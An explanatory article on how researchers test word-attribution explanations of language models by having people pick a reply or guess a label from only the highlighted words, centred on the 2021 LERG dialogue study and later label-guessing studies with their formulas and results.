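# Testing explanations by asking people to pick a response from only the highlighted parts of the input

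## What is a response-picking study?

A response-picking study is an experiment that tests explanations of a language model's behaviour. People see only the few words of an input text that an explanation marks as important, and they pick from a list the response that best fits them. If the explanation marks the words that mattered, people should often find the right response without the rest of the text.

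*Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation* (Tuan, Pryor and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of this kind on dialogue models, which are programs that reply to messages in a conversation. The instructions to participants include a sample question in which a message is cut down to "__roses cost __" and the task is to choose the best of four replies. Reply A is "They are only $20 a dozen." and reply D is "Perhaps you'd be interested in red roses." Reply B is a plain yes, and reply C is a question about air sickness.

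The answer is A. The whole message reads "What would the roses cost me?", and two of its six words are enough to show that somebody wants a price. Only A gives one. Reply D is tempting because it repeats the word "roses" and A does not. Some questions in the study were much harder. One showed "wait __ what __ of __", and the replies included an offer to wait inside a restaurant, a plan for a birthday party after a stay in hospital, and "what's the problem?" The restaurant reply also contains "wait", but with only three words shown, it is hard to be sure that this makes it right.

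### The parts of the design

Every response-picking study has the same seven parts:

- The model is the system whose behaviour needs explaining. Tuan and colleagues used two language models that they had trained further on everyday conversations.
- The attribution method is a procedure that gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the model's output. This is the thing under test.
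- The cut-off turns those scores into highlights, meaning the parts of the input that the method ranks as most important. Tuan and colleagues kept the top 20%, so the roses question, with a third of its words showing, is kinder than the real ones. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets for testing explanations, kept as many words as human annotators had marked on average. A minimum score also works as a cut-off. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, used one on film-review sentences of about 20 words, and it left between four and six words, depending on the method.
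- The masked input is what participants see: the input with everything except the highlights hidden.
- The candidate set is the list of responses they choose from. The candidates that count as wrong are the distractors.
- The answer key settles what counts as correct. It can be the reply that a human originally gave, the model's own output or, where the text belongs to a category, the true label. If the key is the model's output, participants have to match the model even where it was wrong. If it is the human reply, as in the 2021 study, they have to match a person who had nothing to do with the model.
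- The score is the share of questions that participants get right.

With four candidates, blind guessing gets 25% right, so a score needs to be compared with controls. Three are useful. A random-highlights condition shows as many words as the real highlights, but picks them at random. An options-only condition shows the candidates and none of the input. A full-input condition shows the whole input, which gives a practical upper limit.

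### How an attribution method scores words

The simplest method is to remove one word, run the model again and see how the probability of its output changes. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*. A language model was partway through an answer, and its likeliest next word was "complete", with a probability of 14.4%. (A model spreads probability over a very large vocabulary, so even the likeliest word can have a low probability.) When they deleted only the earlier word "and", the probability of "complete" dropped to 8.5%. This was below "significant", which stayed at 12.1%, so the model's prediction changed.

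This method goes by the name of leave-one-out, and Wallace and colleagues write it as a subtraction:

importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

Here f(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to output y given input x. The word "and" scores 0.144 − 0.085 = 0.059. Scoring every word in the text this way produces a ranking. A word gets a negative score if removing it raises the probability.

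Removing words one at a time can miss importance that several words share. If a film review expresses praise in four ways, deleting one leaves three that still support the prediction. Other methods get around this problem or don't delete words at all. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sorts them into families. LIME, a widely used method from 2016, alters the input many times and fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs, using each word's weight as its score. Shapley methods, from game theory, average a word's effect over many combinations of the other words. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. Attention methods use the weights with which the model combines information from different words. Researchers have recently adapted these methods to current language models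 and to outputs many words long.

The methods can rank the same words very differently, so anyone who relies on the rankings needs a way to check them. Wallace and colleagues made 66 sentences in which "terribly" strengthens praise by taking positive film reviews, replacing "great" with words such as "impressive" and adding "terribly" in front. They then used three methods to rank the words in each sentence from most negative to most positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.1 with a gradient method, which means it was nearly always the most negative word, and 1.68 with plain leave-one-out. It was 7.9 with their own version of leave-one-out, which replaces the model's probability with a measure of how well the training examples support the prediction.

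### Sufficiency and necessity

One kind of check needs no people at all. Researchers feed the model an altered input and see whether its output survives. A sufficiency test keeps only the highlights: are they enough to recover the output? A necessity test removes the highlights and keeps everything else: does the output change? DeYoung and colleagues, who call necessity "comprehensiveness", define the two as

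sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

necessity = m(x) − m(x without r)

where x is the whole input, r is the highlights, and m is the probability that the model gives to its original output. Good highlights have a low sufficiency figure and a high necessity figure, which is easy to get the wrong way round.

In their example, a model answers a multiple-choice question with "forest". Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives "forest" a probability of 0.90 on the whole question, 0.80 on the highlights alone and 0.30 with the highlights removed. Sufficiency is then 0.10 (lower is better) and necessity is 0.60 (higher is better), so the highlights do well on both. On the dataset that this question comes from, LIME had a measured sufficiency of 0.143 and necessity of 0.223, averaged over several cut-offs. It did better on both than ranking the words at random, which scored 0.224 and 0.072, but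 the model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

In a response-picking study, a person replaces the model in a sufficiency test, picking a response from only the highlighted parts of the input. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) describe the same replacement for a label-guessing study, in which people see a masked text and guess its category, such as positive or negative. One part of their system extracts a snippet of the text, and another predicts the label from the snippet alone. For the human test, they "simply substitute a human user" for the second part.

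Replacing the model with a person is simple, but people can draw on knowledge that the model may lack or not use. Someone who sees "roses cost" knows about florists, prices and what customers usually ask, and can rebuild most of the question from that. The design also has no human version of the necessity test, since participants never see the message with the highlighted parts removed.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

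Researchers want explanations to be faithful and plausible, among other things. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of both terms. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

An explanation can have either one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations, which can produce convincing reasons that may have nothing to do with the model's prediction. In the example from Jiang and colleagues, a highlight on the word "and" would be accurate but would look like a mistake. Such words do not seem rare. Jiang and colleagues collected 150 words whose removal changed a model's prediction even though the same model, when prompted, had labeled them irrelevant.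 Human annotators rated 87% of them as superfluous to the reasoning.

The third term is simulatability. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, usually with the help of an explanation. The tests for it go back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which proposed several simplified tasks that ordinary people could do instead of experts doing their real work. In forward simulation, people get an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also get the output and say what change to the input would produce a different one.

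Some researchers define faithfulness in terms of simulatability. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) adopts the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg would object to any test that relies on human judgement, because they think such judgement measures plausibility.

A response-picking study is closest to forward simulation, but its participants see only the highlighted parts of the input, while participants in forward simulation see the whole input and the explanation. The right answer can also be a human reply, whereas in forward simulation it is always the model's output, even if that output is false. A response-picking study that uses human replies as the right answers does not, strictly speaking, measure simulatability, because participants can answer every question correctly without predicting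 the model's output.

### Why researchers ask for a choice

Asking people whether they find the highlights helpful would be easier, but it reveals little about whether the explanation works. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate explanations from 1 to 7 on how well they showed the reasons for a model's prediction, and then to predict what the model would do with an altered version of the text. In 640 responses about film reviews, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, a range that includes zero. Hase and Bansal note that their failure to find a link does not show that none exists.

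In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practised choosing the best age for fictional Americans to claim Social Security, the state pension. After each practice question, a third of them got a useful explanation, a third got one that deliberately contained no new information, and a third got none. Everyone then took a test without help. People who had seen the useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than people who had seen the empty ones, yet the two groups reported being equally satisfied. Compared with no explanations, the useful ones raised the bonus money that people earned for accuracy, but the difference in errors was not statistically significant.

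People can even give higher ratings to explanations that help them less. *Graphionale* (2026) compared diagrams of a language model's reasons with similar reasons in text. On verbal problems, the diagrams reduced over-trust and helped people correct errors, but people liked them less. On visual puzzles, the diagrams satisfied people more but made them worse at judging when to trust the model. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier research, where how explainable a system seems is closely related to trust but only modestly related to accuracy. Of these experiments, only Hase and Bansal's included explanations that score individual words, so there is little evidence about highlights in particular. Still, it seems safer to record what people can do with an explanation than how they feel about it, since most people will answer the question correctly from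 "__roses cost __" even though it isn't satisfying to read.

The other alternative is to let people write their own replies, but these are hard to mark. Tuan and colleagues note that "How are you today?" has many acceptable answers, depending on the person's mood and situation. Someone who sees "roses cost" might reasonably write a price, an apology for having sold out or a question about how many roses the customer wants. A marker would have to decide which of these match the original reply, and that decision would again depend on opinion. Tuan and colleagues chose a multiple-choice task partly to get more agreement between participants. Hase and Bansal made a similar decision about counterfactual simulation. They altered the inputs themselves and had people predict the result, because asking people to invent the changes would have been harder to do at scale.

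Researchers can mark choices automatically, and every participant answers the same question. But the difficulty depends heavily on the distractors. If reply D had been "Fifteen dollars for a small bunch", the roses question would have had two good answers, and one of them would have been marked wrong.

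## How did the 2021 dialogue study work, and what did it find?

Tuan and colleagues presented their study in 2021 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. They used the response-picking study to compare their new attribution method for dialogue models, LERG (Local Explanation of Response Generation), with older methods. They also ran two tests that involved only the model.

### Why replies are hard to explain

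Most of the evidence that attribution methods work had come from classifiers, which choose from a short list of outputs. A film-review classifier has two, positive and negative, so an explanation only has to show which words pushed the model towards one of them. A dialogue model builds its reply word by word. With a vocabulary of 40,000 words, it can produce about 10^46 different ten-word replies, many of which would suit the message.

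Words in a reply also often have no counterpart in the message, whereas almost every word in a translation has one in the source. "Good. Thank you for asking." is an ordinary reply to "How are you today?", but the two can't be paired word by word, even though "good" answers "how are you". Tuan and colleagues wanted a method that could find links like this. In their examples, LERG linked "hot potato" in a reply to a message about reducing the price of gasoline, and "thanks" to a polite "would like". It didn't always work, and one explanation connected "carry" with "bags", "suitcases" and "luggage" when it should have grouped "carry-on luggage" together. Tuan and colleagues point out that a mistake like this can come from the model or from the explanation method.

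### How LERG scores words

LERG gives a score to every pair made up of one input word and one reply word. The version that did best in the study, LERG_S, builds on the Shapley methods:

score of input word i for reply word j = average over S of [ log P(reply word j | S and word i) − log P(reply word j | S) ]

S is a random subset of the other input words. Both probabilities are also conditioned on the earlier words of the reply, because the model generates the reply from left to right.

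Suppose the message is "Roses cost?" and the human reply is "They are only $20 a dozen." The table gives invented probabilities for the reply word "$20".

| Input words the model sees | Probability of "$20" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.001 |
| "roses" | 0.002 |
| "cost" | 0.010 |
| "roses" and "cost" | 0.040 |

LERG_S scores "cost" by adding it to each subset of the other words, which here are the empty subset and "roses". Adding "cost" to nothing makes "$20" ten times as likely, and the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30. Adding it to "roses" makes "$20" twenty times as likely, for a logarithm of 3.00. The average, 2.65, is the score for "cost". The same steps for "roses" give 0.69 and 1.39, with an average of 1.04, so "cost" ranks first. The two scores add up to 3.69, the logarithm of 40, and "$20" is 40 times as likely with the whole message as with none of it. Tuan and colleagues want any explanation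 of generated text to add up in this way, at least approximately, and they prove that LERG does.

For each word in a 15-word message, there are 16,384 subsets of the other words to try, so the method uses a sample. Tuan and colleagues used 1,000 altered versions of each input and changed at most half of the words in each. The scores therefore describe what a word adds when at least half of the message is still there, but participants in the human study saw the word with four-fifths of the message missing.

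LERG_S differs from Shapley-w, the Shapley method it was compared with, mainly in using a logarithm. (The "w" marks a version without the usual weights on different subsets.) Shapley-w uses plain differences in probability, which favour reply words that were already likely. Suppose the message raises the probability of the reply word "a" from 0.50 to 0.60. That is a rise of 0.10, compared with 0.039 for "$20". On the logarithmic scale, "a" gains 0.18 and "$20" gains 3.69, which better fits the idea that the message mattered more to the price.

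The second version, LERG_L, makes a similar change to LIME. It fits the weighted sum to the ratio of the probability with the altered input to the probability with the original input. So the study directly compares LERG_S with Shapley-w and LERG_L with LIME.

### The scores explain a reply that the model did not write

These calculations always use the reply that a human gave in the original conversation, which the model might never have written. Tuan and colleagues avoided model-written replies for two reasons. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so any reply it writes is only one of many it could have written. Errors also build up as it writes, since each word depends on the ones before.

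These reasons are sensible, but the choice changes what the highlights mean. Suppose the model, on its own, would have answered the roses question with "We have red ones and white ones." LERG would still look for the input words that make "They are only $20 a dozen" more likely. Its scores could be accurate without explaining why the model would have talked about colours.

It also means that LERG uses the correct reply when it chooses which words participants will see. It highlights the words that best support that reply, and participants then have to find the reply in a list. Random highlights are chosen without using the reply. This comparison seems fair for testing whether LERG can find the words that connect a message to a given reply, but it is a weaker test of whether LERG explains what the model does.

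### From word pairs to highlights

A 15-word message and a 10-word reply produce 150 scores, but participants see a single set of highlighted words. Choosing those words requires merging the ten scores for each input word into one, and Tuan and colleagues do not say how they did it. Tuan's doctoral dissertation, *Achieving Human-like Chatbots from Reasoning and Optimization Perspectives* (2024), has a chapter on the same study but gives no rule either.

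Adding the scores would be natural, because the logarithms for the reply words add up to the logarithm for the whole reply. Taking the highest score for each input word would also be reasonable, but it can produce different highlights. If one input word scores 0.5 for each of six reply words, and another scores 2.0 for one reply word and 0 for the rest, adding ranks the first word higher, 3.0 to 2.0. Taking the highest score ranks the second word higher, 2.0 to 0.5. The released code, *LERG*, includes an evaluation script for the tests on the model. That script must merge the scores somehow, so anyone repeating the study could start there.

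Tuan and colleagues also don't say which model they explained in the human study. They had trained two on DailyDialog, a collection of conversations about everyday topics. One was a GPT-based language model, and the other was DialoGPT, which its makers had already adapted to conversation. Newer models have long since surpassed both.

### The questions and the participants

Tuan and colleagues randomly chose 200 conversations in which the message had at least ten tokens (words or pieces of words), to leave out messages too ambiguous for anyone to answer. This rule also excludes "How are you today?", their own example of why dialogue is difficult, and the roses question from their instructions. The results therefore cover longer messages, which tend to contain more that a person can recognise.

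For each conversation, participants saw the top 20% of tokens, which comes to two in a message of ten and four in a message of twenty. They chose between four candidates:

- the reply that the human had given
- two replies drawn at random from other conversations
- one reply drawn at random from another point in the same conversation

Tuan and colleagues explain that this method should make people interpret the highlights instead of just picking the reply that repeats a highlighted word. The last candidate is probably the hardest to reject, since it is likely to be about the same topic. A participant who can tell only the topic can often rule out the two replies from other conversations, and then has a 50% chance of choosing correctly between the remaining two.

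The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Three workers answered each question for each of six attribution methods and for random highlights, and rated their confidence from 1 ("low confident") to 5 ("high confident"). Tuan and colleagues give a total of 600 answers, which must be the number per method (200 conversations times three workers), so the whole study would have collected about 4,200. None of the seven accuracy figures matches a whole number of answers out of 600, so either the totals differed slightly or they averaged the answers in some other way.

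Workers earned $0.15 for every five questions, which Tuan and colleagues estimated took about 30 seconds. That is $18 an hour, and about $126 in wages for the whole study. At that pace, workers had about six seconds per question to read a broken message and four replies, choose one and rate their confidence. That may be enough for "__roses cost __", but answers to harder questions probably reflect first impressions more than careful attempts to work out the missing words.

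The question "wait __ what __ of __" shows three tokens at 20%, so the full message had about 15. Each of the three words appears in a different candidate: "wait" in the restaurant reply, "of" in the birthday reply and "what" in "what's the problem?" The fourth candidate, an enthusiastic agreement to go, contains none of them. Anyone matching words would have had a three-way tie, so the recipe worked here as Tuan and colleagues intended. They don't say which reply was correct or which method chose the words. The topic is also hard to guess, because "what" and "of" fit almost any conversation, and "wait" could mean waiting for a friend or asking someone to stop talking.

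But the procedure can't guarantee this, because random drawing doesn't control which words the candidates contain, and a true reply often repeats a word from the message it answers. In another question, the correct reply could easily have been the only one containing a highlighted word. Tuan and colleagues do not report how often that happened.

### What people got right

The table gives Tuan and colleagues' results in order of accuracy. The last column, calculated from their figures, compares each method with random highlights.

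| Highlights chosen by | Accuracy (%) | Confidence (1–5) | Points above random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 34.75 | 2.81 | −1.40 |
| Random choice | 36.15 | 3.00 | – |
| Gradient | 42.52 | 2.97 | 6.37 |
| LIME | 46.37 | 3.26 | 10.22 |
| LERG_L | 47.97 | 3.24 | 11.82 |
| Shapley-w | 53.65 | 3.20 | 17.50 |
| LERG_S | 56.03 | 3.35 | 19.88 |

People who saw only the fifth of the message that LERG_S highlighted picked the human reply 56% of the time. Tuan and colleagues compare this with the 25% expected from guessing. Random highlights are a better comparison, and people who saw those picked the human reply 36% of the time. About 11 of the 31 points between guessing and LERG_S can therefore be gained without an attribution method.

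A few things could explain those 11 points. A fifth of a message will sometimes reveal the topic, however the words are chosen. Somebody who recognised the topic in half of the questions and guessed blindly in the others would get 37.5%, which is close to the actual figure. The correct replies may also have looked more natural than the distractors, but the study had no options-only condition to check this. It had no full-input condition either, so we don't know whether people would score far above 56% with the whole message.

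At least for these conversations, showing people the words with the most attention helped no more than showing them random words. Attention did 1.4 points worse, a gap too small to mean much. This is the most useful negative result in the table, because attention weights are easy to obtain and look like an explanation.

LERG's own contribution is fairly modest. LERG_S beat Shapley-w by 2.38 points, and LERG_L beat LIME by 1.60. Most of the 20-point lead over random highlights comes from the Shapley approach, which Shapley-w already used. Tuan and colleagues call LERG_S's advantage significant, but the significance tests they describe apply to the experiments on the model, so it is unclear whether a gap of this size in the human study is reliable.

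Between random highlights and LERG_S, accuracy rose by 20 points, but confidence rose by only 0.35 on a five-point scale. The methods' ranking by confidence also doesn't match their ranking by accuracy well. People were more accurate with gradient highlights than with random ones, but very slightly less confident. Among LIME, LERG_L and Shapley-w, the method with the highest accuracy had the lowest confidence. If Tuan and colleagues had asked only for confidence, LIME would have looked better than Shapley-w, although people were 7 points less accurate with it. This fits what Hase and Bansal found when they asked people to rate explanations. These are averages over all questions, so they don't show whether a person was more confident on the questions they got right.

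### What happened when the model took the test

The other two tests measure necessity and sufficiency without participants. Both use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 12 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 12 equally likely words. Given the whole message, the GPT-based model had a perplexity of 12.35 on the human replies, and DialoGPT had 11.83.

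For necessity, Tuan and colleagues removed the highlights and calculated

PPLC_R = exp( (1/m) [ −Σ log P(y_j | x_R, y_<j) + Σ log P(y_j | x, y_<j) ] )

Here x is the whole message, x_R is what remains after the removal, y_j is word j of the human reply, y_<j is the reply words before it, and m is the number of reply words. The result is the perplexity after the removal divided by the perplexity before it. A value of 1 means the highlights made no difference, and higher values are better.

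For sufficiency, they kept only the highlights, x_A, and calculated the perplexity directly:

PPL_A = exp( −(1/m) Σ log P(y_j | x_A, y_<j) )

Lower values are better here. On necessity, LERG_S beat Shapley-w by 12.8% and LERG_L beat LIME by 2.2%. On sufficiency, LERG_S led by 5.1% and LERG_L by 3.4%.

These percentages help explain the abstract, where Tuan and colleagues report improvements of 4.4% to 12.8%. The 4.4% matches the relative gain in the human study, from 53.65% to 56.03%, which is a difference of 2.38 percentage points. So the range seems to describe only LERG_S. LERG_L improved on LIME by about 3.5% in the human study, and its gains in all three tests are below 4.4%.

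The page for *LERG* has results for each method, apparently from the GPT-based model. The table below shows some of them, with the Shapley method labeled "SHAP" as it is on the page.

| Highlights chosen by | PPLC_R with the top 20% removed (higher is better) | PPL_A with the top 50% kept (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.09 | 16.98 |
| Random choice | 1.15 | 17.84 |
| Gradient | 1.19 | 16.17 |
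| LIME | 1.37 | 14.34 |
| LERG_L | 1.39 | 13.89 |
| SHAP | 1.40 | 13.63 |
| LERG_S | 1.56 | 12.43 |

The 20% column is the closest match to the human study, because it measures how removing the top fifth of the message affects the model, and people saw only the top fifth. The seven rows rank in the same order as they did with people, including attention below random highlights. This is encouraging for both kinds of test. People had no access to the model's probabilities, yet the words that helped them most were generally the ones whose removal affected the model most. One likely reason is that words specific to a conversation, such as "roses", help anyone predict the reply. That would produce the same order even if people and the model used the words differently.

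The labels in the page's sufficiency column are probably the wrong way round. They run from 50% to 90% of the message kept, which would mean that the model gets worse as it sees more of the message, even when the words kept are chosen at random. Removing a random half of the message multiplied the perplexity by 1.4449, and 12.35 times 1.4449 is 17.84, the figure that the page lists for random words at "90%". The table above therefore treats the figures listed at "90%" as the results for 50%.

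Under either reading, the model always had at least half of the message, while people had only a fifth. The model's version of the test was therefore much easier, and these results can't show how well it would have done with "wait __ what __ of __".

Given the half of the message that LERG_S highlighted, the model had a perplexity of 12.43, almost the same as with the whole message. Given 80%, its perplexity fell to 11.44, which is better than with the whole message. Tuan and colleagues take this as a sign that LERG_S finds the relevant words and avoids those that add uncertainty. That is true, but LERG_S chooses words by how much they raise the log probability of the human reply, and perplexity is calculated from the same log probability. Leaving out the lowest-scoring words should therefore make the reply look more likely almost by design. Shapley-w uses plain probabilities, so these tests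 suit it less well. The human study doesn't favour LERG_S in this way, and LERG_S's lead over Shapley-w was smallest there.

Tuan and colleagues also ran the perplexity tests on personalised conversations and on summaries of documents, and found similar trends. The human study covered only DailyDialog.

### Later uses of the method

No one seems to have published a repeat of the response-picking task with new participants. Tuan reports the original results again in the 2024 dissertation, with the same seven accuracy figures and confidence ratings, and adds no new controls. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) lists 17 challenges in explaining generated text, from creating datasets to evaluating the explanations.

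Other researchers have used the scores without the human task. *Explaining Large Language Model-Based Neural Semantic Parsers (Student Abstract)* (2023) applies LERG to models that turn a question into a formal database query. Shapley-based methods again gave the most faithful explanations, but attention was more faithful than both LIME and LERG_L, the reverse of the dialogue result. Questions and database queries share many names and terms, and Tuan and colleagues had noted that attention can detect direct links between words. Attention's poor result in 2021 may therefore be partly due to the kind of text.

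The researchers in the 2023 study judged the plausibility of LERG_S explanations themselves. They rated 85% of the explanations plausible where the model's query was correct and 70% where it was wrong. They rated the rest partially plausible, and none completely implausible. These numbers are hard to compare with the 56% from 2021, because the researchers could see the whole question and the model's output, and had no wrong answers to choose from.

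## What happens when people guess a label from the highlighted words?

Researchers asked people to guess labels from highlighted words before they asked anyone to pick responses, and they have tested more attribution methods with label guessing. The answer choices are the classifier's own categories for every question, so researchers don't have to find distractors. The main studies date from 2018 to 2024 and used classifiers much smaller than current language models, but the difficulties with scoring and comparison would be the same today.

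### Ten words from a film review

In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced L2X, a method that trains a second neural network to pick the words that carry the most information about a model's output. They used it on a film review classifier that was about 90% accurate. Mechanical Turk workers then judged the sentiment of 500 reviews from only the ten words L2X picked in each, about 4% of an average review. Their judgements matched the model's label 84.4% of the time. The model, given only the same ten words, matched its original label 90.8% of the time.

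The 84.4% isn't comparable with the 83.3% that Chen and colleagues cite for people who read whole reviews, though they call human accuracy "even higher" with ten words. The 83.3% comes from *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018), a paper about fooling classifiers by changing a few words or letters. Its human test used 200 reviews on which two different attacks had both fooled the model, and these may be harder to judge than most. It also scored people against the true labels, not the model's. A full-input condition would have shown similar workers the same 500 reviews in full and scored them against the model's labels. Someone who always recognised the true sentiment would have scored about 90%, because the model was wrong on about a tenth of reviews.

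The test also had no condition with randomly highlighted words, so we don't know how much of the 84.4% depended on L2X's choice of words. In a second test with a different classifier, workers saw one whole sentence per review and matched the model 77.4% of the time.

In *An Additive Instance-wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) compared L2X with LIME and their own method, AIM, which trains a network to score every word for every possible label. Thirty university students judged 50 film reviews from the ten words each method chose, without knowing which method had chosen them. They could answer "positive", "negative" or "neutral / can't decide". The study used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so the model's label matched the true label.

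| Method | Accuracy without undecided answers (%) | Undecided (%) | Accuracy with undecided answers as wrong (%) | Model keeps its prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 90.10 | 8.41 | 82.5 | 99.62 |
| L2X | 83.03 | 12.22 | 72.9 | 84.80 |
| LIME | 84.13 | 19.22 | 68.0 | 79.00 |

The first two columns of figures are from the human study. The third combines them and is approximate because Vo and colleagues averaged accuracy over students. The last column shows how often the model, given only the ten words, made the same prediction as before.

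Vo and colleagues left out the undecided answers, which puts LIME slightly ahead of L2X. If those answers are counted as wrong, LIME comes last and the order matches the model's. It isn't obvious which way of scoring is fairer, because highlights that leave people undecided don't convey a label but don't mislead anyone either.

LIME probably left more students undecided because 37% of its highlights were punctuation or common words such as "the", compared with 8% of AIM's. In a review that calls a film "the worst movie ever produced" and repeats "worst" several times, AIM highlighted "worst" three times. LIME lists each distinct word only once, so it filled the other places with words such as "of", "the" and "to". Some of AIM's lead may come from how the methods handle repeated words rather than how well they find the important ones.

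### Scoring the guess and the confidence together

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, used label guessing as one of three tasks. They compared seven attribution methods and two kinds of random highlights (single words and short phrases) on classifiers of Amazon product reviews and of scientific abstracts.

- In the first task, people saw a text with highlights from a good classifier and from a poor one. Both had given the text the same label, and people said which classifier seemed more reasonable.
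- The second task was label guessing. People saw up to three words or phrases and nothing else. The answer key was the model's label, even for the half of the texts where the model was wrong.
- The third task used texts on which the model was unsure. People saw its predicted label and probabilities, with up to three words or phrases for that label and three against it, and guessed the true label.

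Right answers scored 1 if confident and 0.5 if hesitant, while wrong answers scored −1 if confident and −0.5 if hesitant. In the first two tasks, people could also answer "no preference", which scored 0.

This scoring rewards people whose confidence matches their accuracy, but the average is hard to interpret. A method gets 0.5 if everyone is right but hesitant, or if everyone is confident and a quarter of them are wrong. The average for random guessing also depends on the number of labels. It is 0 with two labels, but −0.33 for confident guesses with three, as in the abstracts (computer science, mathematics and physics).

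LIME scored highest on label guessing, with 0.69 on reviews and 0.70 on abstracts, compared with 0.06 and 0.07 for random words. When the model was wrong, LIME still scored 0.64 on both datasets, so its highlights often led people to the model's mistaken label. DeepLIFT, a method that traces the output back through the network's layers, scored lower. With single words on reviews, it scored 0.37 when the model was right and 0.04 when it was wrong.

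But LIME's advantage disappeared in the other two tasks, where its averages were between −0.02 and 0.03. In the third task, every method scored about 0.5 on reviews the model had classified correctly and about −0.5 on those it had misclassified, which suggests that people mostly accepted the label they saw. So highlights can make the model's label easy to guess without helping people notice when it is wrong.

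One of the exceptions was an abstract for which a method gave "the Wasserstein distance" and "derive policy gradients" as evidence for physics. The participant recognised the subject as computer science and confidently chose that label, although the model had given computer science a probability of only 0.07. The participant got the right answer by knowing the subject, and such knowledge can also help people in a label-guessing task.

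### Seven methods, with 5 to 40 words

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these studies, *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*. They used BERT, a language model from 2018, to classify film reviews as positive or negative and news items as world, sports, business or science. From each dataset they took 100 texts that the model had classified correctly. They chose words to highlight in each text using seven attribution methods and at random, then showed people only 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 of those words, with dots in place of the rest. This made 4,000 questions per dataset.

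The main experiment involved 400 workers, and a follow-up involved another 400. Five workers answered each question, and no worker saw the same text twice. They could choose a label or "I don't know". A question counted as right only if the correct label got more votes than any other answer, including "I don't know", so two correct votes and three "I don't know" votes counted as a failure.

The overall score is a weighted average that gives more weight to the harder word counts:

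score of method j = Σ over k of w_k × p_jk

w_k = average accuracy over all word counts / (5 × average accuracy with k words)

Here p_jk is the accuracy of method j with k words. On film reviews, the five-word questions get a weight of 0.235 and the 40-word questions 0.180. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Highlights chosen by | Film reviews, 5 words | Film reviews, overall | News, 5 words | News, overall |
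|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 74 | 82.3 | 79 | 82.0 |
| Gradient | 75 | 79.5 | 65 | 72.9 |
| Attention, all layers | 66 | 78.5 | 73 | 76.9 |
| Attention, last layer | 53 | 66.9 | 56 | 72.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 52 | 53.5 | 61 | 68.1 |
| Input × gradient | 46 | 52.1 | 61 | 71.5 |
| Random choice | 25 | 42.9 | 46 | 64.1 |
| LIME | 30 | 39.0 | 33 | 62.9 |

On both datasets, Integrated Gradients came first and LIME came last, below random highlights. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

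The random scores depend heavily on the kind of text. On film reviews, the score is 42.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because "I don't know" counts as wrong. On news, it is 64.1%, far above the 25% expected from guessing, because a few words, such as the name of a football club, can reveal the topic. News items are also short. Four that Vo and colleagues print from a similar collection have between 27 and 43 words, so people shown 40 words were probably reading most of the item, whichever method had chosen the words. All eight scores at that length lie between 73% and 81%, which suggests that even the full text would not get people much above 80%. The 79% for Integrated Gradients with five words is therefore very good.

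### Right with few words, wrong with more

Showing people more words did not always help. With Integrated Gradients, accuracy on film reviews went from 87% with 20 words to 80% with 30, and back to 87% with 40. Lu and colleagues use the term "flip" for cases where people recognise the label from a few words but get it wrong with more. In their example, people correctly judged a review as negative from 5 and 10 words, which included "problem". They got it wrong with 20, 30 and 40 words, and Lu and colleagues suspect that the added word "well" misled them.

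Flips were common. On film reviews, they affected 28 of 100 texts with Integrated Gradients, 42 with random highlights and 54 with LIME. On news, they affected 10 to 29, depending on the method. A single word can change how people read the others. Lu and colleagues contrast these flips with image recognition, where someone who recognises a cat from a few pixels will almost never stop recognising it when more appear.

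Some flips must be luck, however, because different workers judged the same text at each length. If people had an independent 80% chance of success at each of the five lengths, about 56 texts in 100 would flip even without misleading words. Real texts vary in difficulty, so this overstates the effect, but the number of flips still isn't simply the number of texts with misleading words. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) also varies how much of a film review people see.

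### Texts that the model got wrong

In the follow-up, Lu and colleagues used texts that the model had misclassified, 100 from each dataset. With five words from Integrated Gradients, accuracy fell from 74% to 21% on film reviews and from 79% to 50% on news. They conclude that the methods also work on the model's mistakes, because the highlights lack the words that point to the correct label.

This conclusion is hard to accept, because the answer key was still the true label. If a method shows people exactly why the model wrongly classified a review as positive, they should answer "positive", but that counts as wrong. They also get no credit if the highlights are meaningless and they answer "I don't know". A low score can therefore come from a very good explanation or a useless one. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni avoided this problem by using the model's label as the key. Most of the seven methods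 also must be given a label to explain, and Lu and colleagues don't say whether they supplied the model's label or the true one.

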